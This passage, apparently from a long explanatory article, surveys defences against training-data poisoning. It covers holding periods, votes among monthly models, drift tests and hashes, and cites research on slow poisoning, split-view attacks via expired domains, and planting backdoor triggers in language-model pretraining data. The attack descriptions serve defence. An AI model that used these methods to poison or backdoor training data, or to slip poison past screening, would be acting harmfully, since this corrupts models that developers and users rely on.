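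The prompt uses a coin because training makes the model more likely to give answers that received upvotes. If the prompt ordered the model to make the false claim, the model would already be almost certain to make it, so the vote would change its behavior little.

The researchers first put false examples directly into the training data to measure how much this kind of training can change what a model claims. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model gave the false answer to 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. An ordinary user can't insert examples directly, so these figures are the most an attacker might achieve. But Hillel and colleagues report that prompts and votes alone can teach a model false facts, fake financial news and insecure ways of writing code. They trained models with about seven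 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

As with other targeted attacks, a general quality test would probably miss this one. Waiting for other users to correct the votes wouldn't help much either, because hardly anyone else will ask about an animal that doesn't exist. Grouping the held votes by account should work better, since it would be easy to notice that one account had upvoted 200 answers about wags within a month.

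The operator could also train a trial copy of the model on the held votes and compare its answers with those of the current model. The attacker's prompts contain the question the attacker wants to influence, so the operator could take test questions from the held data. If the current model's answers show no knowledge of wags and the copy's answers describe them in detail, the operator can trace the change to particular votes and reject them before the update. This follows from how the attack works, but Hillel and colleagues' description of the attack doesn't establish how well the comparison would perform.

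Filtering the votes alone may not be enough. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack on language models that survived all 11 data-level defences tried against it, and recommends examining the trained model as well. Testing a trial copy lets the operator do this while users still have the old model.

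## What does a holding period guarantee against an attacker who starts early?

A trial model, a filter or a vote can miss poison that looks ordinary enough. A holding period also protects a model even when nobody recognises the poison, because data that arrived too late for training can't affect the model. The value of this protection depends on when the attacker began, and Wang and Feizi's work on timestamps gives a way to calculate it.

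### Measuring an attack by time

Most guarantees against poisoning assume a limit on the number of examples an attacker can add. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use the robust-training vote from the introduction, in which each added example can change at most one model's vote. For at least half of the test images, they proved that the prediction would stay the same after more than 500 added images on MNIST's handwritten digits, but after only nine on CIFAR-10's photographs. Guarantees with such limits aren't much help to a model trained on public submissions.

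Wang and Feizi put no limit on the number of poisoned examples and measure time instead, using the birth dates that an attacker cannot set directly. Divide time into equal periods, such as months, and number them. Let $T$ be the last period from which the operator collects data, and let $a$ and $b$ be the birth dates of the earliest and latest examples that the attacker tampers with. Counted in whole periods,

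$$\text{earliness}=T-a+1,\qquad \text{duration}=b-a+1 .$$

Suppose data collection ends in December (month 12) and the attacker poisoned data from May to July (months 5 to 7). The attack has an earliness of 8 months and a duration of 3 months. Both numbers are the same whether the attacker poisoned one example in each of those months or a million.

Earliness also depends on which model the attacker wants to corrupt. For a model trained at the end of the following January, the same attack has an earliness of 9 months, but its duration is still 3 months because the attacker has done nothing since July.

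### What a plain hold guarantees

Consider a plain hold, in which the operator leaves the last $h$ periods out of training and does no screening. Its guarantee follows from the definitions above and needs no experiment. A model trained at the end of period $T$ uses only examples with birth dates up to $T-h$. If the attack's earliness is at most $h$, then

$$T-a+1\le h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\ge T-h+1 .$$

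Every poisoned example is therefore newer than the newest training example, so the training set is the same as it would have been without the attack. The same training procedure, with the same random choices, then produces the same model. This holds no matter how many examples the attacker added, how well the attacker disguised them, or whether they contained a backdoor.

The guarantee ends abruptly. With a hold of three months and an attack that took place on a single day in month 10, successive models fare as follows:

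| Model trained at the end of | Newest data in training | Earliness of the attack | Is the poison in the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 10 | Month 7 | 1 | No |
| Month 11 | Month 8 | 2 | No |
| Month 12 | Month 9 | 3 | No |
| Month 13 | Month 10 | 4 | Yes, unless screening catches it |

From month 13 on, the hold does nothing to limit the damage, and the poison stays in the training set for as long as the operator trains on data from month 10.

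The proof also requires that held data have no other way to influence training, and screening can violate this condition. Suppose the operator lets daily micro-models vote on which data to admit, as in the method of Cretu and colleagues. An attacker who started poisoning the data five days ago controls up to five votes, which could be enough in a close vote to decide whether the operator keeps a sound example from three weeks earlier. An attacker could also use the waiting time to tamper with outside evidence, for instance by undoing a good reversion on Wikipedia.

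Screening therefore helps against attackers who started before the hold, but gives those who started during it a little influence. If the tests can only admit or reject examples, these later attackers can affect which older examples are admitted but can't get their own into the training set. If the operator also relabels held examples, as with malware, later attackers might change some labels too. To keep the strict guarantee, the operator has to base every decision on a reference set and thresholds fixed before the hold began, and give up the later evidence that was one of the reasons for waiting.

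### One model for each month

Wang and Feizi call their own defence, the vote among models from different periods, temporal aggregation. The latest $k$ models vote on every input. If $f_i$ is the model from period $i$, the prediction for an input $x$ is

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{i=T-k+1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\bigl[f_i(x)=y\bigr],$$

which is simply the answer with the most votes.

An attack with an earliness of $\tau$ periods can only have reached the last $\tau$ models, since the others were trained on data from before it began. In the worst case, all $\tau$ suspect models vote for the same wrong answer. Let $N_y$ be the number of votes for answer $y$ among the $k-\tau$ older models. The attack cannot change the prediction $y$ if, for every other answer $y'$,

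$$N_y>N_{y'}+\tau .$$

With 24 monthly models and an attack that began up to 8 months before the end of data collection, only the last 8 models are suspect. If 13 of the other 16 answer "sport" and 3 answer "politics", "sport" still wins 13 to 11 even if all 8 suspect models vote for "politics". If the older models had split 12 to 4, the worst case would be a tie at 12 each, and the outcome would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

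The operator can check this for each prediction by counting the votes of the 16 older models. An attack doesn't change those votes, so the operator doesn't need to know whether one is under way.

The vote can't guarantee anything unless the older models outnumber the suspect ones. With 24 monthly models, it can therefore cover attacks that began at most 11 months before, however large the majority.

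An attack of limited duration could have happened at any time, so the operator can't assume that the oldest models are sound. If the attack lasted $d$ periods, the condition has to hold for every block of $d$ consecutive models, with $N_y$ and $N_{y'}$ counting only the votes outside the block and $d$ replacing $\tau$. A lead of more than $2d$ votes is always enough. For example, if the vote is 19 to 5, a six-month attack could at worst switch 6 votes to the other side, making the result 13 to 11.

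A prediction can be safe by one measure but not by the other. Suppose the 16 older models split 13 to 3 for "sport" and the 8 newest all vote for "politics", so "sport" wins 13 to 11. No attack that began within the last 8 months can overturn this result. But a one-month attack a year earlier could have produced a tie by changing one vote.

The proof assumes that the models share nothing the attacker can poison. If all 24 start from one pretrained model, or use a vocabulary that the operator rebuilds each month from the newest text, then poison in the shared part can affect every vote.

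The same reasoning applies to backdoors. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting defences protect against them as long as the trigger doesn't work on a model trained without any poison. In the face-recognition attack with the smile filter, a model that never trained on the attacker's pictures should not associate the filter with an authorised user. If a pattern also works on clean models, the older models will vote for the wrong answer along with the newer ones. A plain hold has the same limitation, because the pattern will also work on the clean model it delivers.

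### Six years of headlines

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on 191,939 news headlines that span 71 months. The task was to sort headlines by topic. To imitate a service that keeps collecting data, they updated the model every month and tested each version on later headlines.

A sizable share of the predictions was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before the end of data collection. When attacks were measured by duration instead, the range was 6 to 9 months. A lower range is expected because an attack of limited duration could have hit any of the models, while one that began within a set time before the end could have hit only the newest.

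These figures are proven for particular predictions, so they hold against any attack within the time limit, including ones nobody has invented yet. With 24 monthly voters, the method can guarantee at most eleven months, so for some predictions it did about as well as it can.

But the remaining predictions had no such guarantee. An attacker who wants to change one particular answer needs only one input on which the models disagree, and such inputs are easiest to find among unusual or ambiguous headlines. Even where the guarantee holds, it only means that the vote returns the answer it would have given without the attack, and that answer may be wrong.

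The headlines suit this method well because there were about 2,700 a month on average, enough to train a simple topic classifier on each month separately. A service that collects 50 labelled examples a month would have to train each model on a longer period. With one model per quarter, an attack that lasts a single day spoils the whole quarter's vote, and one that runs from one quarter into the next spoils both votes.

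The benchmark measured the vote rather than a holding period, so it supports holding data back only indirectly, by showing that a model can gain real protection from the order in which its data arrived.

### What each defence protects

A hold and a vote fail against different attacks. The table compares an eight-month hold with a vote of 24 monthly models:

| Attack | Plain hold of 8 months | Vote of 24 monthly models |
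|---|---|---|
| Began within the last 8 months | No prediction changes | No change where the 16 older models agree strongly enough |
| Took place in a single month, a year ago | All the poison is in the training set | At most one vote changes |
| Began 12 months ago and is still going on | Four months of poison are in the training set | Half of the votes are suspect, so nothing is certain |

A hold protects every prediction equally until the poison is old enough to pass it, after which it gives no protection. The vote protects only predictions with a clear majority, but it can still limit a short attack to the month in which it happened, even once the poison has passed the hold. The vote also recovers by itself, because the model from the poisoned month drops out after 24 months.

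The vote can use last month's data, which an eight-month hold excludes, but the 23 older models may outvote the newest one on what it learned from that data. Voting also takes more computing because all 24 models must answer each query, though the operator trains only one new model a month.

An operator can combine a holding period with the vote. If the 24 voters cover the months before a hold of $h$ months, an attack with an earliness of $\tau$ reaches only $\tau-h$ of them. With a three-month hold, the 13 to 3 majority from the earlier example would protect against attacks that began up to 11 months before the end of data collection, instead of 8. The longest earliness the vote could cover would rise from 11 months to 14. The hold would not improve the guarantee for duration, because a six-month attack that ended before the hold can still turn six votes. These results follow from the same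 definitions, but the main benchmark did not measure them.

For most operators, a short hold combined with a vote seems more useful than a long hold alone. Few could accept eight-month-old training data, and a hold of a few weeks stops only an attacker who is in a hurry. The vote makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by adding poison in one burst and then waiting.

### Attackers who respond to the model

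Bose and colleagues call Wang and Feizi's setting the closest to their own but criticise its attacker as too passive. That attacker may spread the poison over a long time but prepares it all at once, for a dataset that is already complete. Earlier research found that attackers who respond to the model as it learns can do more damage.

The criticism seems right about the setting, but it affects some guarantees more than others. An attacker who watches the model still can't change data that arrived before the attack began, so a plain hold and the vote's guarantee for earliness both work as well against this attacker as against any other.

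The guarantee for duration is less secure, because a corrupted model can influence the data that the operator collects later. Suppose an attacker poisons a spam filter in March and then stops. In April the filter starts sending a competitor's messages to the spam folder. Users rarely look there, so they don't correct the label, and April's training data contain the same mistake. The corruption lasts at least two months, though the attacker was active for only one. An operator who relies on attacks being short should therefore measure their length until the data are sound again, which may be long after the attacker leaves.

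Some attacks continue indefinitely, for example when a small fraction of a service's users are malicious. Such an attack soon exceeds any limit on how early it starts or how long it lasts, so neither a hold nor a vote by period gives a guarantee, even if only one example in a thousand is poisoned. Bose and colleagues' bound on average damage covers this case, at least for simple models.

### Attacks in most periods

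In 2008, Cretu and colleagues recognised the problem of long-lasting attacks. To build their micro-models, they divided about 500 hours of network traffic into slices, and slices of three to five hours worked well. They assumed any one attack would be concentrated in a small part of that time. A worm, for instance, spreads quickly and then fades as defenders repair or disconnect the infected machines.

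They expressed the assumption as a condition on the voting threshold. Let $V$ be the largest share of micro-models that may flag an item before the operator removes it, and $N_p$ the largest share that any single attack has poisoned. The threshold has to satisfy

$$1-V>N_p .$$

If an attack has poisoned 20% of the micro-models, the other 80% can flag it, so the operator has to set $V$ below 80%. For an attack present in 90% of the slices, $V$ would have to be below 10%, and the operator would then throw out a lot of harmless but unusual traffic.

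Cretu and colleagues concede that the assumption fails for persistent and targeted attacks. They propose that each site build a second model from the traffic that its vote removed and share this model with other sites. If traffic that looks normal at one site matches another site's model of abnormal traffic, the first site inspects it more closely. An attacker who has been present at one company for months would also have to be just as well established at its partners and blend in with the normal traffic of each. This could help operators who hold similar data, but not an operator whose data are unlike anyone else's.

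More recent theory suggests that the difficulty is not specific to voting. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study models that learn from a sequence of batches, called tasks, without returning to old ones. They consider defences that limit how far each task can move the model, and ask whether its error still shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows. The attacker may add random noise or shift the data in a chosen direction.

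| Tasks poisoned | Size of the poison in each task | Direction | Does the error shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Limited | Shifted | No guarantee |
| A fixed share | Unlimited | Shifted or random | No guarantee |
| A limited number | Unlimited | Shifted or random | Yes, with a test that rejects suspect tasks |
| A fixed share | Limited | Random | Yes |

When an attacker keeps shifting a fixed share of the tasks, the model can't distinguish the poison from a genuine change in the data. A defence strict enough to block the poison also blocks genuine changes that the model should learn. Holding each task longer wouldn't help unless the operator learned something about the task in the meantime.

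Hu and Duan designed a test for the case where the number of poisoned tasks is limited. It compares consecutive updates, because a single large update may mean either that a bad task has moved a good model or that a good task is correcting a model corrupted by earlier poison. Their score combines the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the score is far above its recent average, at least one of the two tasks is suspect. The test can't determine which, so the operator discards both updates and restores the model from before them.

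In effect, each update is provisional until the next task arrives. This resembles a hold of one period, except that the operator delays the final decision about a trained update instead of holding back the raw data.

With $K$ poisoned tasks among $T$, Hu and Duan prove that the final error is at most of the order

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance the operator accepts of ever rejecting a sound task by mistake. If the attacker poisons 10 tasks and then stops, the limit is ten times lower after 1,000 tasks than after 100. If the attacker keeps poisoning one task in ten, $K$ grows along with $T$, the limit rises without end, and the guarantee becomes worthless. The proof covers only linear models, an attacker who changes labels and nothing else, and tasks that all follow the same underlying rule. It therefore excludes real concept drift.

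Hu and Duan count poisoned tasks, while Wang and Feizi measure the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If an attacker poisons data in January and again in December, the duration is 12 months but the count is 2. The count is often the fairer measure for a vote among monthly models too, since this attacker has corrupted only two of them.

In experiments, Hu and Duan divided each of two image collections into 100 tasks and poisoned 10 of the tasks in each at random. The test found every attack, both on a pretrained network with only its last layer learning and on a smaller network trained from scratch. The pretrained network's accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Without the defence, its accuracy showed no clear sign of the individual attacks, so an operator watching only accuracy would probably have missed them.

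However, each detection discards two updates, so ten attacks can remove up to 20 of the 100 tasks. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could exploit this by sending obvious poison in every second task, which might stop the model from learning anything. Hu and Duan acknowledge that rejection becomes useless when nearly every task is poisoned. For that situation, they propose a defence that accepts all the tasks and makes the model less sensitive to the features an attacker could exploit most, but its guarantee covers only random noise of limited size.

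## How can an attacker outlast or sidestep the holding period?

An attacker who starts early can wait for the hold to end, but the poison still has to pass the operator's tests. It may pass if the attacker increases the amount so slowly that no batch looks unusual, or resubmits it whenever someone removes it. An attacker can also change the content after the operator approves it, or corrupt the reference data and dates the operator relies on.

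### A little more poison each week

Many tests compare a new batch with recent ones, so they can miss poison that grows slowly. The seven-day rule from the introduction has this weakness. Suppose the share of "malicious" files starts at 40%, and the rule initially allows a deviation of 6 percentage points from the average of the previous seven days. If an attacker raises the share by 1 point a day, each day is at most about 4 points above that average, so it normally passes. After 30 days the share is 70%. The steady rise also increases the standard deviation, which loosens the limit.

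Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested slow poisoning on a detector that looks for unusual traffic in a large computer network. They used data from Abilene, a network with 12 sites. Every five minutes, the detector receives the volume of traffic on 54 links. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the four main patterns in which these volumes vary together. Let $y$ be one set of 54 measurements, and $Py$ the part of it that the four patterns explain. The detector raises an alarm if the unexplained part is too large:

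$$\lVert y-Py\rVert^2>q .$$

The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack that floods one route through the network with traffic. The detector normally misses about 4% of these attacks. For a week beforehand, the attacker adds varying amounts of extra traffic to the route. The detector uses PCA, which finds the directions in which data vary most, so after retraining on that week's data it treats large swings on the route as normal. When the extra traffic averaged 10% of the usual volume, the detector missed 24% of attacks.

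In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker adds a little traffic in the first week and more each week after that. The name comes from the folk tale that a frog will not notice water heating up slowly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later account by many of the same researchers, explains that the operator screened the data each week by removing everything the current detector flagged, then retrained on the rest. But, as with the moving centre in Kloft and Laskov's detector, each addition the detector accepted made it more likely to accept a slightly larger one.

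Rubinstein and colleagues report that when traffic grew by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks. A later account compares four schedules, in which the poison grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two faster schedules greatly increased the number of missed attacks within a few weeks. The two slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

The researchers did not try a holding period, and whether one would help depends on when the operator runs the test. Suppose the operator holds each week's traffic for four weeks. If the operator tests the traffic at the end of the hold, the detector has just trained on the week before the one it is testing, so the attack works as it did without a hold. If the operator instead tests the traffic when it arrives, the detector's training data are five weeks older than that traffic. Growth of 5% a week then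 adds up to a 28% difference, which is much easier to detect.

### Comparing with older data

The best reply to slow poisoning is to compare each batch with a fixed reference set from before the attack, as well as with the latest batch. The table shows some measured property of the data that grows by 5% a week:

| Week of the attack | Change from the week before | Change from the fixed reference set |
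|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% |
| 8 | 5% | 48% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |

If the operator allows a change of up to 20% from the reference set, the attack fails in week 4. Growth of 1% a week would stay within that limit until week 19, but the attacker would have to keep the attack going unnoticed for that long.

Concept drift limits this method, because honest data also move away from an old reference set, at a rate that varies. In *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) studied more than 3,500 programs from three malware families over more than five years. They measured how similar later programs in each family were to a randomly chosen early one. The similarity hardly changed, and a retrained classifier was about as accurate as the original. With data this stable, an operator could use the same reference set for years, and a slow attack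 should stand out. But they compared programs only after removing the encryption or compression that hides much malware, and they warn that other families may drift more.

The operator could also add up small changes until they become noticeable. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does this with a running total

$$S_t=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{t-1}+Q(t)-\mu-k\bigr),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the measured property, $\mu$ its normal value and $k$ a small allowance for noise. The operator investigates if $S_t$ exceeds a limit. In the example of the malicious files, let $\mu$ be 40 points, $k$ 1 point and the limit 10. If the share rises by exactly 1 point a day, the total after six days is 15, so the test catches on the sixth day an attack that the seven-day rule would miss for a month.

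CUSUM needs a stable baseline, though. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested ways to detect gradual drift in the observations of agents that had learned to move. CUSUM raised false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift, because the agents' ordinary prediction errors varied too much over time. The study did not involve poisoned training data, but an operator whose data changes over time could have the same problem.

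### When slow poisoning fails

Slow poisoning does not always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested it on a detector for industrial plants. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and then reconstructs them, and it raised an alarm when it reconstructed a reading badly. The operator regularly retrained the detector, using only new readings that had raised no alarm.

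The attacker in these tests could falsify sensor readings and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. The attacker tried to move the readings gradually towards the false values planned for the real attack, such as a low water-level reading that would make a full tank overflow. The attacker also had to keep the retrained detector from raising false alarms on clean data, since these could reveal the tampering.

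The method worked on some simple artificial signals when the planned attack was fairly small. The researchers then used data from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. They tried to hide ten attacks that had been carried out on the plant, but the detector resisted all ten attempts. They left out five other attacks on sensors whose normal behaviour had changed between the training and test data. The result covers only sensors the detector could model well, and drifting sensors might be easier to poison.

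One likely reason for the difference is that the plant's detector judged each reading together with those around it, so a false value had to fit several overlapping stretches of data. A tank's level also has to be consistent with the flow of water into it, whereas the attacker on the network could add traffic to a route fairly freely. The network's detector also trained only on the latest week, while the plant's detector kept its old training data, so a large amount of clean data diluted any new poison. An operator worried about slow poisoning could keep some old data in the training set, though the set would then be less current.

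### Trying again after each removal

A hold that relies on moderators gives them time to remove a bad example, but the attacker can submit it again. Carlini and colleagues assumed one attempt per article when they estimated the success rate of frontrunning. They note that an attacker could keep repeating an edit on a chosen article after editors revert it, which would improve the chance that it reaches the snapshot.

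If each attempt has a chance $p$ of surviving the hold, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $m$ attempts survives is

$$1-(1-p)^m .$$

If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past a one-day hold, in line with the Wikipedia data, and tries once before every monthly snapshot, they have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in a year.

This is probably too high for a single page, because moderators who have reverted an edit twice may watch the page or block the account. An attacker can get around this by spreading the attempts over many pages and accounts. Running many accounts that appear to belong to unconnected users is known as a Sybil attack.

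An attacker can also use fake accounts to corrupt the evidence an operator is waiting for. Huang and colleagues note that a public webmail service may have many malicious users who would deliberately mislabel email, though they consider it unlikely that people would do this in their own spam filter. If the service holds email for a week to see how users label it, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can supply 1,000 wrong labels.

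An operator can make it harder for an attacker to succeed through persistence by restarting the holding period whenever somebody reverts or disputes an example. If a moderator has just removed an edit and another account has just restored it, the edit should not qualify because its first version arrived a month ago. The operator can also keep a record of rejected examples and hold close copies for longer. These rules prevent an attacker from wearing moderators down by resubmitting the same material, but they don't stop one who rewrites it each time.

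For data from the open web, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. As with accounts, it is hard to tell whether the sites are independent, although websites usually cost more to set up. The rule would also exclude legitimate images that appear on only one site.

### Content that changes after approval

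Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the images from the original sites. Publishers do this to save storage and avoid copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion images, which would take up several hundred terabytes.

The images in a dataset can change even if its list of web addresses stays the same. In split-view poisoning, an address leads to a harmless image when the dataset's creators collect it and to a malicious one when somebody later downloads it for training. An attacker can do this without breaking into a website, by buying a domain name that expired because its owner stopped paying for it. The buyer then decides what appears at all of that domain's addresses.

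Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in these datasets had expired and what they would cost. At prices from July 2023, \$60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. This sounds like very little, but it is about 41,000 images in the first dataset and 75,000 in the second. The table gives the results for a budget of \$1,000:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for \$1,000 | Downloads per month |
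|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |

To count the downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the images. They returned an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nobody's data.

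They also tested whether so few images could do harm by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. In another test, the same number of images made a safety filter treat a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The attacker could not change captions in either test. They also looked for signs that someone had already used this attack on LAION-400M or Conceptual Captions 3M, and found none.

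Waiting makes split-view poisoning easier if the operator stores only the images' addresses and not the images. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because some of the earliest domains had expired while the dataset was being collected, which took nearly a year. An operator who tests the images behind a list, holds the list for six months and then downloads the images again gives the attacker six more months to buy expired domains.

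### Testing the same bytes that the model trains on

A cryptographic hash can reveal such a change. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short code, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The dataset's publisher calculates the code $h=H(x)$ for each original image $x$ and includes it in the list. Whoever later downloads an image $x'$ from the same address keeps it only if

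$$H(x')=h .$$

Checking hashes also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of these matched their original hash. Websites routinely resize, crop or recompress images, which changes their hashes. Rejecting every mismatch would have left only a third of the original dataset.

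A perceptual hash gives similar codes to images that look alike, so it tolerates small changes. It would keep many of the harmless images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original. The researchers therefore conclude that perceptual hashing would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

A hash also helps only if somebody checks it. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, publish hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified them. After the researchers contacted publishers, those of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they recorded.

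An operator who holds data back can avoid most of this problem by downloading each file once, keeping that copy in the staging area, and using it for both testing and training. It doesn't matter if the website later resizes an image, because nobody downloads it again. The operator then needs a hash only to check that nobody has altered the stored copy. Storing copies takes more space than storing a list of addresses and may not be legal for all material. Where it isn't, checking the publisher's hashes is the next best choice.

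The operator can still revisit a page for evidence about the stored copy. But a new version of the page is a new example, and it needs its own tests and holding period before the operator trains on it. The operator should also test images in their final form if it resizes or compresses them before training, because processing can change what an image shows.

A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone calculated the hash. If the attacker already controlled the page by then, the poisoned image has a valid hash. The list could also come from a dishonest or hacked publisher, who might give different versions to different people. Carlini and colleagues propose a public record of addresses, labels and hashes so that everyone can check that they received the same list.

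### A corrupted reference set

Comparing new data with a reference set works only if the reference set is sound. Suppose an operator has 200 trusted examples, but an attacker has planted six of them (3%). The operator tests a held batch by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing their accuracy on the trusted examples. The poison makes the model get four more of the 194 sound examples wrong, but it also makes the model give the attacker's preferred answer on all six planted ones. If the model trained without the batch was marked wrong on those six, the batch seems to improve accuracy by two examples, and the operator admits a batch they would have rejected using the sound examples alone.

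Experiments often assume that the attacker can't alter the reference data used to screen new data. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), for example, the attacker can alter the training data by up to 10% but can't touch the data used to set the alarm threshold or to test the detector. The paper acknowledges that this may be optimistic if an attacker has compromised the plant's historian, the server that records all its sensor readings. If an operator takes both the new data and the reference set from that server, an attacker who compromises it could alter both.

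The attacker may also target the tool that detects drift in the data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study such attacks on drift detectors for malware. They point out that these detectors differ from malware classifiers in purpose and design, so earlier research on poisoning classifiers does not show how the two would behave together under attack. If an attacker could make poison look like ordinary drift, the operator might respond by retraining on it.

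Poison is most likely to enter a reference set through an update. An old set becomes less useful as the data drift, so the operator adds recent examples, probably ones that have already passed the tests. Any poison among them then affects the screening of later batches, and slow poisoning can begin again. To prevent this, the operator can keep part of the set fixed and update the rest from a different source than the training data. People can also check a reference set of a few hundred examples by hand, although they may not recognise clean-label poison.

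### False dates

A holding period also depends on knowing when each example arrived. If an attacker can give a new file an old date, the file skips the hold. False dates could do even more damage to a vote among monthly models, because an attacker could upload files in one afternoon with dates spread over two years and reach every model the operator retrains.

Some dates are much easier to falsify than others. Singh and colleagues ordered their malware by the timestamp in each program's header. This is reasonable for studying old malware, but whoever makes the file can write any date there. Huang and colleagues note that an email's sender controls its content but not its exact arrival time or the information that mail servers add on the way. Both cases are reasons to count the hold from the first-seen date.

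The holding period also has to run from the date of the content, not the date of its address. In split-view poisoning, a list from 2021 may contain an address whose image the attacker replaced last week. If the operator records a first-seen date for each file's hash, the new image has a new hash and starts its own holding period. Once the operator has trained the model for a given month, it can also close that month's data to additions, so a false date can no longer affect that model.

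## Does holding and screening work for language-model training data?

Language models learn mainly in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it copied from the public web. In post-training, developers train it on much smaller sets of examples, such as questions with good answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Outsiders can influence pretraining by publishing text online, and post-training if the developer accepts examples from the public.

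Pretraining datasets are far too large for anyone to read. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most of this text also has no moderator. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but nobody does this for an abandoned blog. An operator who holds the blog's pages for a month may therefore learn nothing new about them.

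### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to measure a pretraining attack by the share of the training data that was poisoned. By that measure larger models looked safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to publish more to reach the same share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacking a larger model does require more poisoned text.

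The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned this backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in all.

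The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

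Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and the researchers say that more complex ones may need more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, a filter has to miss very few of them. Suppose an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned documents into the staging area. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves 500, twice as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. The filter would have to catch 99% to leave only 100.

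False rejections are less of a problem, because the operator could discard every flagged document without losing much text. The largest model's training set would contain about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000, and discarding them would remove just 0.1% of the text. Reviewing them by hand would be slow and discouraging, since only about one flagged document in 620 would be poisoned even if the filter also caught all 250 poisoned ones.

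### From a comment box to a training set

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, introduced HalfLife, a method for estimating how often this would succeed. Their main example is the public comment section, where an attacker can add text to someone else's page.

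They posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they took stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and replaced existing comments with planted ones of about 37 words. They then processed the pages with the published tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. HalfLife multiplies the chances of passing each stage:

$$P(\text{include})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{comment extracted})\times P(\text{page passes curation}).$$

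Each chance after the first applies only to pages that passed the stage before. The team found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Extraction, which turns a page's code into plain text and drops menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Curation, in which developers filter out text they consider unsuitable, kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. The product is

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

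or about 0.13% of pages. Curation consists of three filters, so the calculation looks like this for a million crawled pages:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Simple rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Tests for English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
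| A classifier that scores the quality of the text | 47.1% | 1,300 |

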